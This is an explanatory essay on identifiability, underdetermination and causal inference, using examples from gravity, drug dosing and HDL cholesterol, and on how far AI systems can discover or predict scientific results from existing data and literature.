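Dropping objects gives $g_0$, the acceleration at the ground. A very sensitive instrument can also detect that the acceleration falls by about three parts in ten million for each metre of height. This fraction equals $p/R$, where $p$ is the exponent in the force law ($2$ for inverse-square) and $R$ is the planet's radius in metres. The measurements therefore fit both an inverse-square law on a planet with a radius of 6,371 kilometres and an inverse-cube law on a planet with a radius of about 9,557 kilometres.

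The $h^2$ term differs between these two planets, so the exponent and the radius are structurally identifiable with perfect data. But over one metre the difference is about eight parts in a million billion, while good instruments for measuring gravity are accurate to a few parts in a billion. The difference is far too small for a physicist in a laboratory to detect, so the exponent and the radius can't be identified in practice.

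The ambiguity disappears when other data are added. Surveyors had measured the Earth's radius long before anyone could detect the change of gravity with height. Newton could also use the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away and accelerates towards the Earth at about 1/3600 of the rate of a falling apple. Since $60^2=3600$, the exponent is 2. This comparison needed no new experiment because astronomers had already made the observations. An AI system that can search many fields at once has an advantage here, because data that cannot separate two parameters in one field may do so easily when combined with data from another.

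### Good predictions from badly known parameters

Undetermined parameters may not matter if the aim is to predict what the system will do. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues argue that biologists worry too much about parameters. Their main example is a 48-parameter model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, which a group including some of them had earlier fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, every parameter's 95% confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model gave precise predictions of how the cells would behave after interventions, and experiments confirmed some of these.

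This is because the parameters can vary widely as long as they vary together, in combinations that barely change the cell's behaviour. Gutenkunst and colleagues call a model "sloppy" if the data determine a few combinations of parameters very well and others extremely badly, with no clear boundary between them. They examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms, and all 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the worst-determined combination was over a thousand times as uncertain as the best. Even when the team assumed perfect equations and 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error, most of the models had many parameters with uncertainties above 100%.

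Measuring each parameter separately was a poor substitute for fitting the whole system. One prediction of the growth-factor model depends on 24 parameters, and a biologist would have to measure all of them to within about 25% to match the precision of the collective fit. That would be very hard in living cells. If any one of about 18 of these parameters were known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction could become useless, even if she had measured the other 23.

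*Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) reports that sloppy models can still be structurally identifiable, meaning that their parameters have unique values in principle, which better experiments could find. Gutenkunst and colleagues agree that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would remove the sloppiness. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the parameters are worth the effort of measuring, which depends on what someone wants to predict.

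A prediction is safe if it depends only on combinations of parameters that the data have already determined. Space agencies can steer satellites without knowing the Earth's mass in kilograms, because only the product $GM$ affects the orbit. But $GM$ isn't enough to predict the pull between two lead balls, which depends on $G$ itself. As Preston and colleagues point out, a parameter that made no difference to the original data can become critical under new conditions.

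This ambiguity can cause serious errors in drug dosing. When a patient swallows a drug, only a fraction $F$ reaches the blood, and it spreads through an effective volume $V$. Blood samples taken after oral doses can determine the ratio $F/V$, but not $F$ or $V$ separately. As an invented example, a drug with $F=0.6$ and $V=30$ litres gives the same oral curve as one with $F=0.3$ and $V=15$ litres. Both pairs correctly predict the effect of another oral dose, but they disagree about an injection. All of an injected dose reaches the blood, so the starting concentration is twice as high with the smaller volume. An analyst who reported the first pair as fact could therefore be wrong about the injection by a factor of two, and the fit to the oral data would not show the error.

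A modeller can test whether a prediction depends on the choice of fit by simulating the new conditions with every set of parameter values that fits the old data and comparing the results. Gutenkunst and colleagues insist on this and say that a prediction from a single best fit is of little value. Computers are good at this work, and it needs no experiment. But all the simulations share the same equations, so they can agree and still be wrong. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) reports that new experiments chosen to determine the parameters better can make omitted processes matter, and the model may then stop fitting altogether.

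### Can an AI system tell when its data are exhausted?

An AI system that stops making progress on a problem may need more reasoning or different data. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a system meant to determine which. Language models propose equations and experiments, then a program with no language model in it calculates the sensitivity matrix of the proposed equations and returns one of three verdicts. The first is that the data already determine the parameters, and the system has not found the answer yet. The second is that a better experiment of the same kind could determine them. The third is that no experiment of that kind can, so the system should either change the kind of experiment or report only the combinations of parameters it can determine.

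The third verdict requires a certificate. The program takes a direction in which the parameters can change without noticeably changing the predictions, and leaves everything an experimenter could choose, such as times, doses and starting conditions, as algebraic symbols. It then checks whether the predicted change along that direction is exactly zero for all values of those symbols. It is exactly zero for the oral drug model, so no schedule of tablets and blood samples can separate $F$ from $V$. Sampling four times as often or for 72 hours instead of 24 did not separate them. Adding an intravenous dose did, and pharmacologists already use this method.

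A zero rate of change does not by itself prove that a parameter can't be determined. Shetty and Braga-Neto give the example $f=b^3x^2$ when $b$ is 0. The rate of change with $b$ is zero for every $x$, yet a single measurement would reveal $b$, because any other value gives a different result. Their program therefore checks that the rank stays the same at nearby parameter values, and issues no certificate if it rises. When the equations are hidden inside a simulator, the program can only test a sample of possible experiments, which gives evidence instead of proof. The certificate also covers only the kind of experiment described to the program, so if the description is too narrow, a parameter can seem impossible to determine when a different experiment would reveal it.

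Shetty and Braga-Neto ran the check on ODEBench, a collection of standard differential equations. Of the 62 systems with unknown constants, 60 were identifiable from the first set of data. One exception was an electrical circuit in which three constants appear only in two combinations, and the program certified that no starting condition could separate the three. The other was a model of harvesting, where one more run from a different starting point was enough to identify the constants. These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favorable. The data had no noise, they included every variable and its rate of change, and the program had the correct equations. Biologists often measure only a few of the variables in a cell and are also unsure of the equations.

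A second test, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), has 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as hidden particles or forces that change over time. An AI system places test particles, watches how they move, and then submits a formula and an explanation in words. It passes a world only if the formula predicts new paths with less than 10% error and a language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds within five attempts, the best result of the 11 models tested. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36%. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a formula early and adjust its numbers without rethinking the physics.

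Shetty and Braga-Neto found another possible reason why systems can predict well but explain badly. In two of the 11 public worlds, systems earn the top explanation grade by attributing the force to a "fractional operator", an unusual mathematical rule, rather than an ordinary power law. But the two descriptions give exactly the same force at every distance, so no permitted experiment can distinguish them. In the published results, which average each AI model's scores in each world, models predicted accurately in 15 cases from these two worlds and failed the explanation grade in all 15. In the worlds where the data could settle every graded claim, they failed in 5 of 9 such cases. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time.

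However, the grading guide for one of the two worlds also mistakenly describes a force that weakens more slowly with distance than usual, when the simulated force weakens faster. That world supplied 11 of the 15 failures, and the mistake alone might have caused them. Excluding that world, the comparison is 4 of 4 against 5 of 9, which chance would produce about 18% of the time. The mathematical finding that the benchmark rewards a distinction nobody can observe does not depend on these counts. Not every low score comes from missing information. A world with hidden dark-matter-like particles was identifiable, but no model's average explanation grade there exceeded 0.56.

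*LLM-IDEA* tests an AI system in a simulated universe that Shetty and Braga-Neto invented, in which two bodies carry hidden charges. Only the product of the charges affects the motion, so charges of 1 and 1 give the same paths as 2 and 0.5. The system had to find the main force law, then a small correction to it, and then infer that a hidden property exists. It completed all three steps in 8 of 8 runs when it saw several pairs of bodies with different charges, and in 1 of 8 when it saw a single pair.

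Shetty and Braga-Neto explain why this comparison does not measure the benefit of their method. The instructions for the runs with several pairs stated that the bodies differ in an unobserved property, which revealed most of the third step. Those runs also had a tool for fitting equations that the others lacked. With several pairs but no tool, all 8 runs inferred the hidden property, but only 2 also found the correction. The runs also shared a memory of judging criteria, and one began with the advice to include properties of each body. With a single pair, no system could pass the strict version of the hidden-property test. The comparison confirms that changing the kind of data can make a hidden property discoverable, but it is poor evidence that an AI system would discover the property unprompted.

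### When whole theories fit equally well

So far the form of the equations has mostly been given and only the numbers in doubt. But different theories can also fit the same observations, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. Le Verrier's calculation for Mercury relied on Newton's law, but also on a list of planets, estimates of their masses and the accuracy of the telescopes. When the calculation disagreed with the observations, astronomers could deduce only that at least one of these was wrong, not which one.

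In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine went further, claiming that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. This is hard to refute logically, but it exaggerates scientists' freedom in practice. Hall's altered exponent made Newton's law of gravity fit Mercury's orbit but then failed for the Moon's. A change that fixes one prediction usually affects many others, so few changes fit a large and varied set of existing results.

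No possible test can distinguish between some rival explanations. Newton believed in absolute space, but by his own laws, adding the same steady velocity to everything in the universe would change no observation. The Sun's absolute speed is therefore structurally non-identifiable, and physicists eventually dropped absolute speed from their theories. The fractional operator and the power law are a similar pair, and choosing between them makes no practical difference within that simulated world.

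More often, the rival theories differ in predictions that nobody has tested. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories may seem equivalent only because of the instruments and background knowledge of the time, so a later measurement may distinguish them. Until someone makes that measurement, an analyst working only from existing data cannot tell which theory is right. Better reasoning can even add rivals, since a more inventive analyst will think of explanations that everyone else has missed and would rightly become less certain.

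When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Simplicity rightly counted against Hall's ungainly exponent. But it is only a guide to which theory deserves a higher prior, and it can mislead. Nordström's theory of gravity describes the field with one number at each point in space and time, whereas Einstein's needs ten. By that measure Nordström's theory is simpler, yet it is false. One could reply that Einstein's theory is simpler in some deeper sense, such as in the principles behind it, but then the choice between theories depends on which sense of simplicity one prefers.

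A preference for simple theories also doesn't help us determine facts that could easily have been otherwise. It may give us reason to prefer an inverse-square law to a more complicated one, but it gives us no reason to think that a detector catches 20% of decays rather than 40%, or that the Earth is 5.5 times as dense as water rather than 5.

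## Can causes be found without intervening?

Rival theories can fit the same observations and still disagree about what would happen if someone changed something. This often happens when two variables are correlated and nobody knows which causes which. Suppose a survey records how much people exercise, $X$, and how good their mood is, $Y$, each in standard deviations from the average. In Model 1 exercise affects mood, and in Model 2 mood affects exercise:

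$$\text{Model 1: }\;X=\varepsilon_1,\quad Y=0.6X+\varepsilon_2\qquad\qquad\text{Model 2: }\;Y=\varepsilon_1,\quad X=0.6Y+\varepsilon_2$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent random influences with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, averages of zero and variances of 1 and 0.64. In Model 1 the variance of $Y$ is $0.6^2\times1+0.64=1$, and the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, which measures how they vary together, is 0.6. Model 2 gives the same variances and covariance. For Gaussian variables, the averages, variances and covariance determine everything a survey could show, so the two models fit any survey equally well.

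The two models predict different results for an experiment. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) write $do(x)$ for an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$ and changes nothing else directly. In both models, people who already exercise at level 2 have an average mood of 1.2. If someone makes a random group exercise at level 2, the group's average mood rises to 1.2 under Model 1 and stays at 0 under Model 2. Surveys of this kind therefore cannot identify the direction of cause, however many people take part.

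*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that the tie disappears when the variables in a linear model are not Gaussian, so the direction of causation becomes identifiable. For example, let $X$ and the noise each be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let $Y$ be their sum. At every value of $X$, the spread of $Y$ is the same. But when $Y$ is 0, $X$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and when $Y$ is 2, $X$ must be exactly 1. No linear model in which $Y$ causes $X$, with noise independent of $Y$, can produce that pattern.

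Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction was known, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. One of the best methods chose the right direction 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. They also simplified the task by assuming that one variable in each pair causes the other and that nothing else causes both. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012) determines the direction for Gaussian variables by assuming that the random influences on all the variables are equally large. That is hard to justify for altitude and temperature, because switching from metres to feet would change the size of the influences on altitude but not on temperature.

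### Graphs and hidden common causes

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes an intervention on a variable as deleting every arrow into it, because the variable's usual causes no longer affect it.

*Confounding* occurs when a common cause affects two variables. Mooij and colleagues give the example that countries with more breeding storks also have more human births, probably because larger countries have more of both. Releasing storks would break the link between a country's size and its number of storks, and the number of births would not change. Selection can also produce a misleading correlation. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that those with good batteries often have broken starters, although neither part's condition affects the other's.

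Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independences, meaning that the same variables become unrelated once others are known. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes two chains of yes-or-no variables. In one, a fair coin sets $X$, then $Z$ copies $X$ with occasional errors, and $Y$ copies $Z$ with occasional errors. In the other, the coin sets $Y$, and the copying runs through $Z$ to $X$. Suppose copying fails 10% of the time between $X$ and $Z$ and 20% of the time between $Z$ and $Y$. The chains then produce identical data, and in both, $X$ reveals nothing more about $Y$ once $Z$ is known. But if $X$ is set to 1, $Y$ equals 1 with probability 0.74 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

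Some graphs do leave a distinctive pattern in the data. If $X$ and $Y$ both affect $Z$ and have no other connection, they are unrelated in general but become related among cases with the same $Z$, as with the batteries and starters. An analyst who finds this pattern can infer that the arrows point into $Z$, if there are no hidden common causes and no influences that exactly cancel. So existing data can reveal parts of a causal graph, but rarely all of it.

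### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. The first is about seeing, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. The second is about doing, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third is about imagining, such as whether the aspirin I took stopped my headache.

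The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every possible system of causes, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. One way to construct this other system is to replace the causal arrows between correlated variables with a single hidden cause that produces all the correlations. More data of the same kind or more computing power would not change this result.

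Experiments also leave some causal questions open. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients survive in both the group given the drug and the group not given it. The drug might do nothing to anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. Both possibilities would produce the same results, so the trial can't establish whether the drug killed a particular patient who took it and died.

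The theorem applies to someone who has data from one level and no other knowledge, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it is not a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Physicists have never moved the Moon, but they can calculate how moving it would change the tides because they know the mechanism. Partial knowledge can also be enough, such as when an analyst knows which variables could affect which, but not the equations, and combines that knowledge with observations.

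The knowledge needed to infer causes has to come from outside the data being analysed. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of this for using experimental results to infer what would have happened if something had been done differently. They show that no amount of experimental data could verify an assumption strong enough to make that inference possible in general.

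### One table, two answers

The most common method of drawing causal conclusions from observations is to adjust for common causes. If $Z$ stands for all the common causes of $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ doesn't affect $Z$, then the *back-door formula* gives the result of an intervention:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

It averages the outcomes of the groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, doctors gave a drug mainly to the severe cases.

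| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (600) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| Severe (400) | 300 | 150 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All (1,000) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 600 | 430 (72%) |

Overall, the recovery rate was 12 points lower among treated patients than among untreated patients. The formula gives a recovery rate of $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.5=74\%$ if everyone takes the drug and $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=60\%$ if nobody does, so the drug raises the recovery rate by 14 points.

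Now suppose that the drug itself makes some cases severe, that the doctors recorded severity after treatment, and that they chose whom to treat by tossing a coin. The numbers in the table could be the same, but adjusting for severity would be a mistake, because it would hide the harm the drug does by making cases severe. The correct answer would be the overall comparison, in which treated patients did 12 points worse. The analyst needs to know when the doctors recorded severity, which the table doesn't show. Dates in the medical records might show it, but they would not reveal a common cause that nobody measured, such as poverty.

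Without any assumption about common causes, the data give only a range for the drug's effect. If everyone had taken the drug, at least the 240 treated patients who recovered would have recovered, and at most all 600 untreated patients would have recovered too. The recovery rate would have been between 24% and 84%. By the same reasoning, the rate if no one had taken the drug would have been between 43% and 83%, so the drug's effect is between −59 and +41 percentage points. A range calculated this way is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so it can never show that a drug works. It rules out the most extreme claims, and further assumptions can narrow it.

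### When circumstances do the intervening

Sometimes events change one variable for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which gives researchers a *natural experiment*. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow compared homes supplied by two water companies during a cholera epidemic. The companies' pipes ran along the same streets, but one company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage two years earlier. In the first seven weeks, cholera killed 37 people per 10,000 houses supplied by that company and 315 per 10,000 supplied by the other. Snow and his helper had to go door to door to find out which company supplied each victim, but they did not have to change anyone's water supply.

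An *instrumental variable* $W$ extends this idea to influences that only nudge $X$. It must affect $X$, share no causes with the outcome $Y$, and affect $Y$ only through $X$. In a linear system, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is then

$$\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W,Y)}{\operatorname{Cov}(W,X)}$$

Suppose a city gives out gym memberships by lottery, and the winners exercise 0.5 standard deviations more than the losers and score 0.3 standard deviations higher on mood. The estimated effect of exercise on mood is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, as in Model 1. Hidden common causes of exercise and mood don't bias this estimate, because the lottery was random. But winning may itself make people happier, and then the estimate is too high.

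*Mendelian randomisation* uses genes as the instrument. Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that raises the level of some substance in the blood is rather like running a lifelong trial of that substance. The main danger is *pleiotropy*, in which the variant also affects the disease through something other than that substance.

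### HDL cholesterol

HDL particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and doctors long called this cholesterol "good". *CANHEART* reports that in observational studies, each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62). But people with low HDL cholesterol also tend to be overweight and to have diabetes, and *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* cites such confounding as a reason these studies provide little evidence about causes.

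Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol had disappointing results in trials. Pfizer stopped its trial of torcetrapib in December 2006 because more patients died on the drug than without it, although it had raised HDL by 72%. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so its failure did not settle whether HDL protects the heart. Trials of niacin, published in 2011, and dalcetrapib, published in 2012, also found no benefit.

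In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues used genetic variants to test whether HDL cholesterol protects the heart. About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the gene *LIPG* that, according to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*, raises HDL cholesterol by about 0.29 standard deviations. If HDL cholesterol protects the heart as much as the observational studies suggested, carriers' odds of a heart attack should be $0.62^{0.29}\approx0.87$ times those of non-carriers. Voight's team compared 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.11. A score combining 14 other variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation of HDL cholesterol (0.68 to 1.26). To check the method, the team used a similar score for LDL, or "bad", cholesterol, and found that the odds of a heart attack more than doubled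 per standard deviation.

These results agreed with the trials, and later trials seemed to confirm them. In 2014, a much larger niacin trial found no significant benefit. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol but did not prevent heart attacks or strokes in a trial published in 2017. That year another trial, REVEAL, found that anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9%, but this drug also lowers LDL cholesterol, which could explain the benefit.

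However, later work has weakened the genetic result. Voight's intervals had only narrowly excluded the observational predictions. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, studied the same *LIPG* variant with almost six times as many cases and found an odds ratio for coronary disease of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95). That interval includes the observational prediction of 0.87, so carriers may be protected about as much as the observational studies implied. Khetarpal, Vitali and colleagues (2021), in *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins*, found that the variant also raises LDL cholesterol and triglycerides, another kind of blood fat, so it does not isolate the effect of HDL cholesterol. Both increases should raise the risk of coronary disease, so they cannot explain why carriers have less of it, but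 they may hide part of a benefit.

Other genes give the opposite result. Thomas and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in HDL cholesterol is associated with an odds ratio of 0.64 when the *LIPG* variant causes it and 1.28 when variants of *LCAT* or *LIPC* do. They suggest that the amount of cholesterol in HDL is only a marker, and that protection depends on how well the body removes cholesterol from artery walls. If so, the effect of raising HDL depends on the method. A trial published in 2024 tested the idea more directly in more than 18,000 patients who had just had a heart attack. About half received infusions of HDL's main protein, and the rest received a placebo. The treatment did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths over 90 days, although four weekly infusions may be too few to undo decades of disease.

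Thomas and colleagues used only statistics from earlier genetic studies, so an AI system could have done the same analysis. It would have had good reason to doubt that every drug that raises HDL cholesterol would prevent heart attacks, but much weaker grounds for predicting what a particular drug would do.

### Experiments already in the record

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that AI scientists using large sets of past observations, such as health records, instead of physical tests could eliminate some hypotheses but could not reliably predict what will happen under new conditions without extra assumptions. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) goes further, claiming that knowledge of interventions "cannot be passively observed in static data" and that a system must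 acquire it by interacting with the world or with a reliable causal model.

This claim is mostly right about health records but wrong about the scientific literature, which includes the results of past interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore does not rule out using reports of randomised trials to answer questions about the effects of interventions. Some published experimental results are wrong, but that is a separate problem.

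A system can also learn how to experiment from records of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained AI agents to imitate recorded experts who experimented before pursuing a goal. The agents could then discover causal links that had never appeared in their training data. They did this by intervening themselves, so the study doesn't show that a system can do without new experiments.

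Past interventions are also a limited guide to new ones. By the end of 2012, published trials had shown that torcetrapib and dalcetrapib, which both block the protein CETP, did not prevent heart attacks. A system that had read those trials could reasonably have predicted that two other CETP blockers, evacetrapib and anacetrapib, would also fail. It would have been right about evacetrapib but wrong about anacetrapib.

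## What can be discovered by reading the existing literature?

Pfizer expected torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks because the drug raises HDL cholesterol, and people with high HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Both findings were correct, but the drug did not prevent heart attacks. *Literature-based discovery*, which means finding an unstated connection by combining published results, relies on arguments of the same form. Some of these arguments have led to useful treatments, but it is hard to tell in advance which will.

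### Joining two literatures

Don Swanson's method starts with a problem $C$, such as Raynaud's syndrome. The searcher reads the papers on $C$ and lists the factors $B$ that they connect with it, which for Raynaud's include viscous blood, platelets that clump too easily and blood vessels that constrict too readily. For each $B$, the searcher then looks through other fields for anything, $A$, that changes it in a helpful direction. The searcher drops any $A$ that a paper already mentions together with $C$, because that link isn't new, and ranks the rest, for example by how many factors connect them to $C$. Fish oil ranks high because it affects all three of the Raynaud's factors listed here.

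Candidates need to be ranked because there can be so many of them. If a disease has 100 associated factors and 100 substances affect each factor, there are up to 10,000 chains, most of which will be worthless. Even a good chain can fail at several points. Suppose that each of two published findings has an 80% chance of being true, and that if both are true there is a 30% chance that the effect is large enough to help patients. If the two findings are independent, the proposal has a $0.8\times0.8\times0.3$, or about 19%, chance of helping patients, which is high enough to justify a cheap trial but far too low to justify treating everyone.

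In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a trial in which they randomly assigned 32 patients with Raynaud's to take fish oil or olive oil, then tested how their fingers reacted to cold. Of the patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks during the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial supported Swanson's idea but was too small to confirm it.

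In 1988, he made his next well-known proposal, connecting magnesium deficiency with migraine through eleven separate factors. Two trials published in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, about 29% of each group improved.

Later researchers automated the search. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, to represent each word as a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity, and the team looked for materials whose embeddings were close to that of "thermoelectric" but which no abstract had yet described as thermoelectric. To test the method, they trained the program only on abstracts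 published before a given year. Its top 50 candidates were on average eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years as a randomly chosen unstudied material.

This was an impressive result for a program with no knowledge of chemistry beyond patterns of words. But the test counted a prediction as a success if scientists later studied the material, whether or not it worked well. A program could score highly just by learning how scientists tend to choose the next material to study.

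### Theories written from thousands of papers

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes THEORIZER, a newer system that has to predict what experiments will find. It reads papers on a topic and writes theories about it. For each question, it finds up to 100 papers and draws up a form listing the relevant variables and results. An inexpensive language model fills in the form for every paper. A second model, GPT-4.1, reads the completed forms, proposes laws and then revises them. Each law comes with supporting evidence and a statement of when it should hold.

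Jansen and colleagues asked 100 questions about artificial intelligence and language processing. They gave THEORIZER papers published up to June 2025 and tested its laws against papers from the following six months. GPT-4.1's training data reportedly ended in June 2024, so it could not have memorised the later results. A language model turned each law into specific predictions and set out in advance what would count for or against them. For each prediction, the score was

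$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{papers in support}}{\text{papers in support}+\text{papers against}}$$

and a law's score was the average over its predictions, leaving out any that no paper had tested. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote theories from memory, without reading any papers. Each method produced one set of theories meant to be accurate and another meant to be novel.

| Aim | Written from | Laws that later papers tested | Average precision |
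|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 45% | 88% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 51% | 90% |
| Novelty | Memory | 4% | 34% |
| Novelty | Papers | 16% | 61% |

Reading made the novel theories much more accurate but made little difference to the cautious ones, which were already about 88% right when the model wrote them from memory. This suggests that the papers contained useful information the model could not easily recall. But the later papers tested only 16% of the novel laws based on reading, and about two-fifths of their evidence went against those laws. Nobody knows how accurate the other 84% are. They may be worse, because researchers tend to test ideas they already find plausible.

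The 61% may also overstate the success rate. AI researchers mostly publish methods that worked, so a prediction that a method will help has a good chance of being supported even if the theory behind it is wrong. Language models also did the grading. Experiments in AI are mostly computer runs, which are much cheaper than experiments in biology, so other researchers tested many of the laws within six months without being asked.

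### Predicting results before they are published

If a model could predict an experiment's result reliably enough, there would be less need to run the experiment. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this with BrainBench, which presents two versions of the abstract of a neuroscience paper. One is the original, and the other has been altered to report a different result. Each language model chose the version with the lower *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text of $n$ words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is to the model:

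$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, and 171 human experts 63% of the time.

The obvious worry is *leakage*, where a model gets the answer in some way other than by predicting it. A model trained on the abstracts could pick out the originals from memory. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for text with a much lower perplexity than its complexity would suggest, and found none. A subtler leak is harder to remove, because scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the result and choose background that leads up to it. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences reporting the result, so they were using the rest of the abstract. Presumably this was partly real scientific inference, though the models may also have been picking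 up the authors' hints.

Unpublished results give better protection against testing a model on answers it has already seen. Also in 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments on Americans, such as whether a message changes people's opinions. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and at 0.90 for studies that had not been published when its training data ended. This is strong evidence that a model can predict the results of some experiments without having seen them. But GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of people's writing about their opinions, and there is no comparable record of what proteins do.

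In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick the better of two competing AI research ideas. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and gave it a tool for finding papers. It chose correctly 77% of the time on ideas from papers published after its training data ended. On a subset about language processing it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, no better than guessing. It also scored 64% on unpublished ideas. OpenAI's o3, a stronger general model without the special training, did no better than chance even when it could search the same papers.

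*SciPredict*, a 2026 benchmark, has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. These scores are much lower than those on BrainBench, partly because BrainBench offers a choice between two abstracts, so guessing earns 50%. The more important difference between the experts and the models was that the experts could tell when to trust their predictions. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought an experiment's outcome could be predicted without running it, and about 5% of the time when they thought it could not. The models were right about 20% of the time in both cases, so their predictions would not help someone decide which experiments they might skip. Newer models may do better, but a higher average score alone would not solve this problem.

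A model that predicts typical results well may also be bad at expecting exceptions. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that language models can connect distant fields, but think that training on published papers makes the models unlikely to contradict the consensus. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two scientific fields and found that the answers converged. This is a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent support. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible, and he later won a Nobel Prize for discovering quasicrystals. Bisht and colleagues suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded his observation. They may be right, but most of Shechtman's colleagues rejected it for years too, so the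 example doesn't show that models are worse than people in this respect.

### Findings that people had already made

Another test is whether an AI system can reach a conclusion that scientists have reached but not published. In a typical run, Kosmos, the system that analysed the brains of cooled mice, reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of code. Experts accepted 79% of the statements they checked in its reports, but a much smaller share of its interpretations. Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven of its findings, including three that people had already made.

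The mouse result is one of the three reproduced findings. Kosmos and the original team shared nine of their top fifteen chemicals, and their estimates of how much the chemicals changed were almost identical ($R^2=0.998$). Both had analysed the same table, so the match shows that Kosmos did the calculation correctly but adds no support to the explanation that the cells were recycling nucleotides. The second finding concerns how conditions during manufacture, such as humidity, affect solar cells made from crystals called perovskites. The third was already in print. Kosmos did not open that paper during its run, but the finding might have been in its language models' training data.

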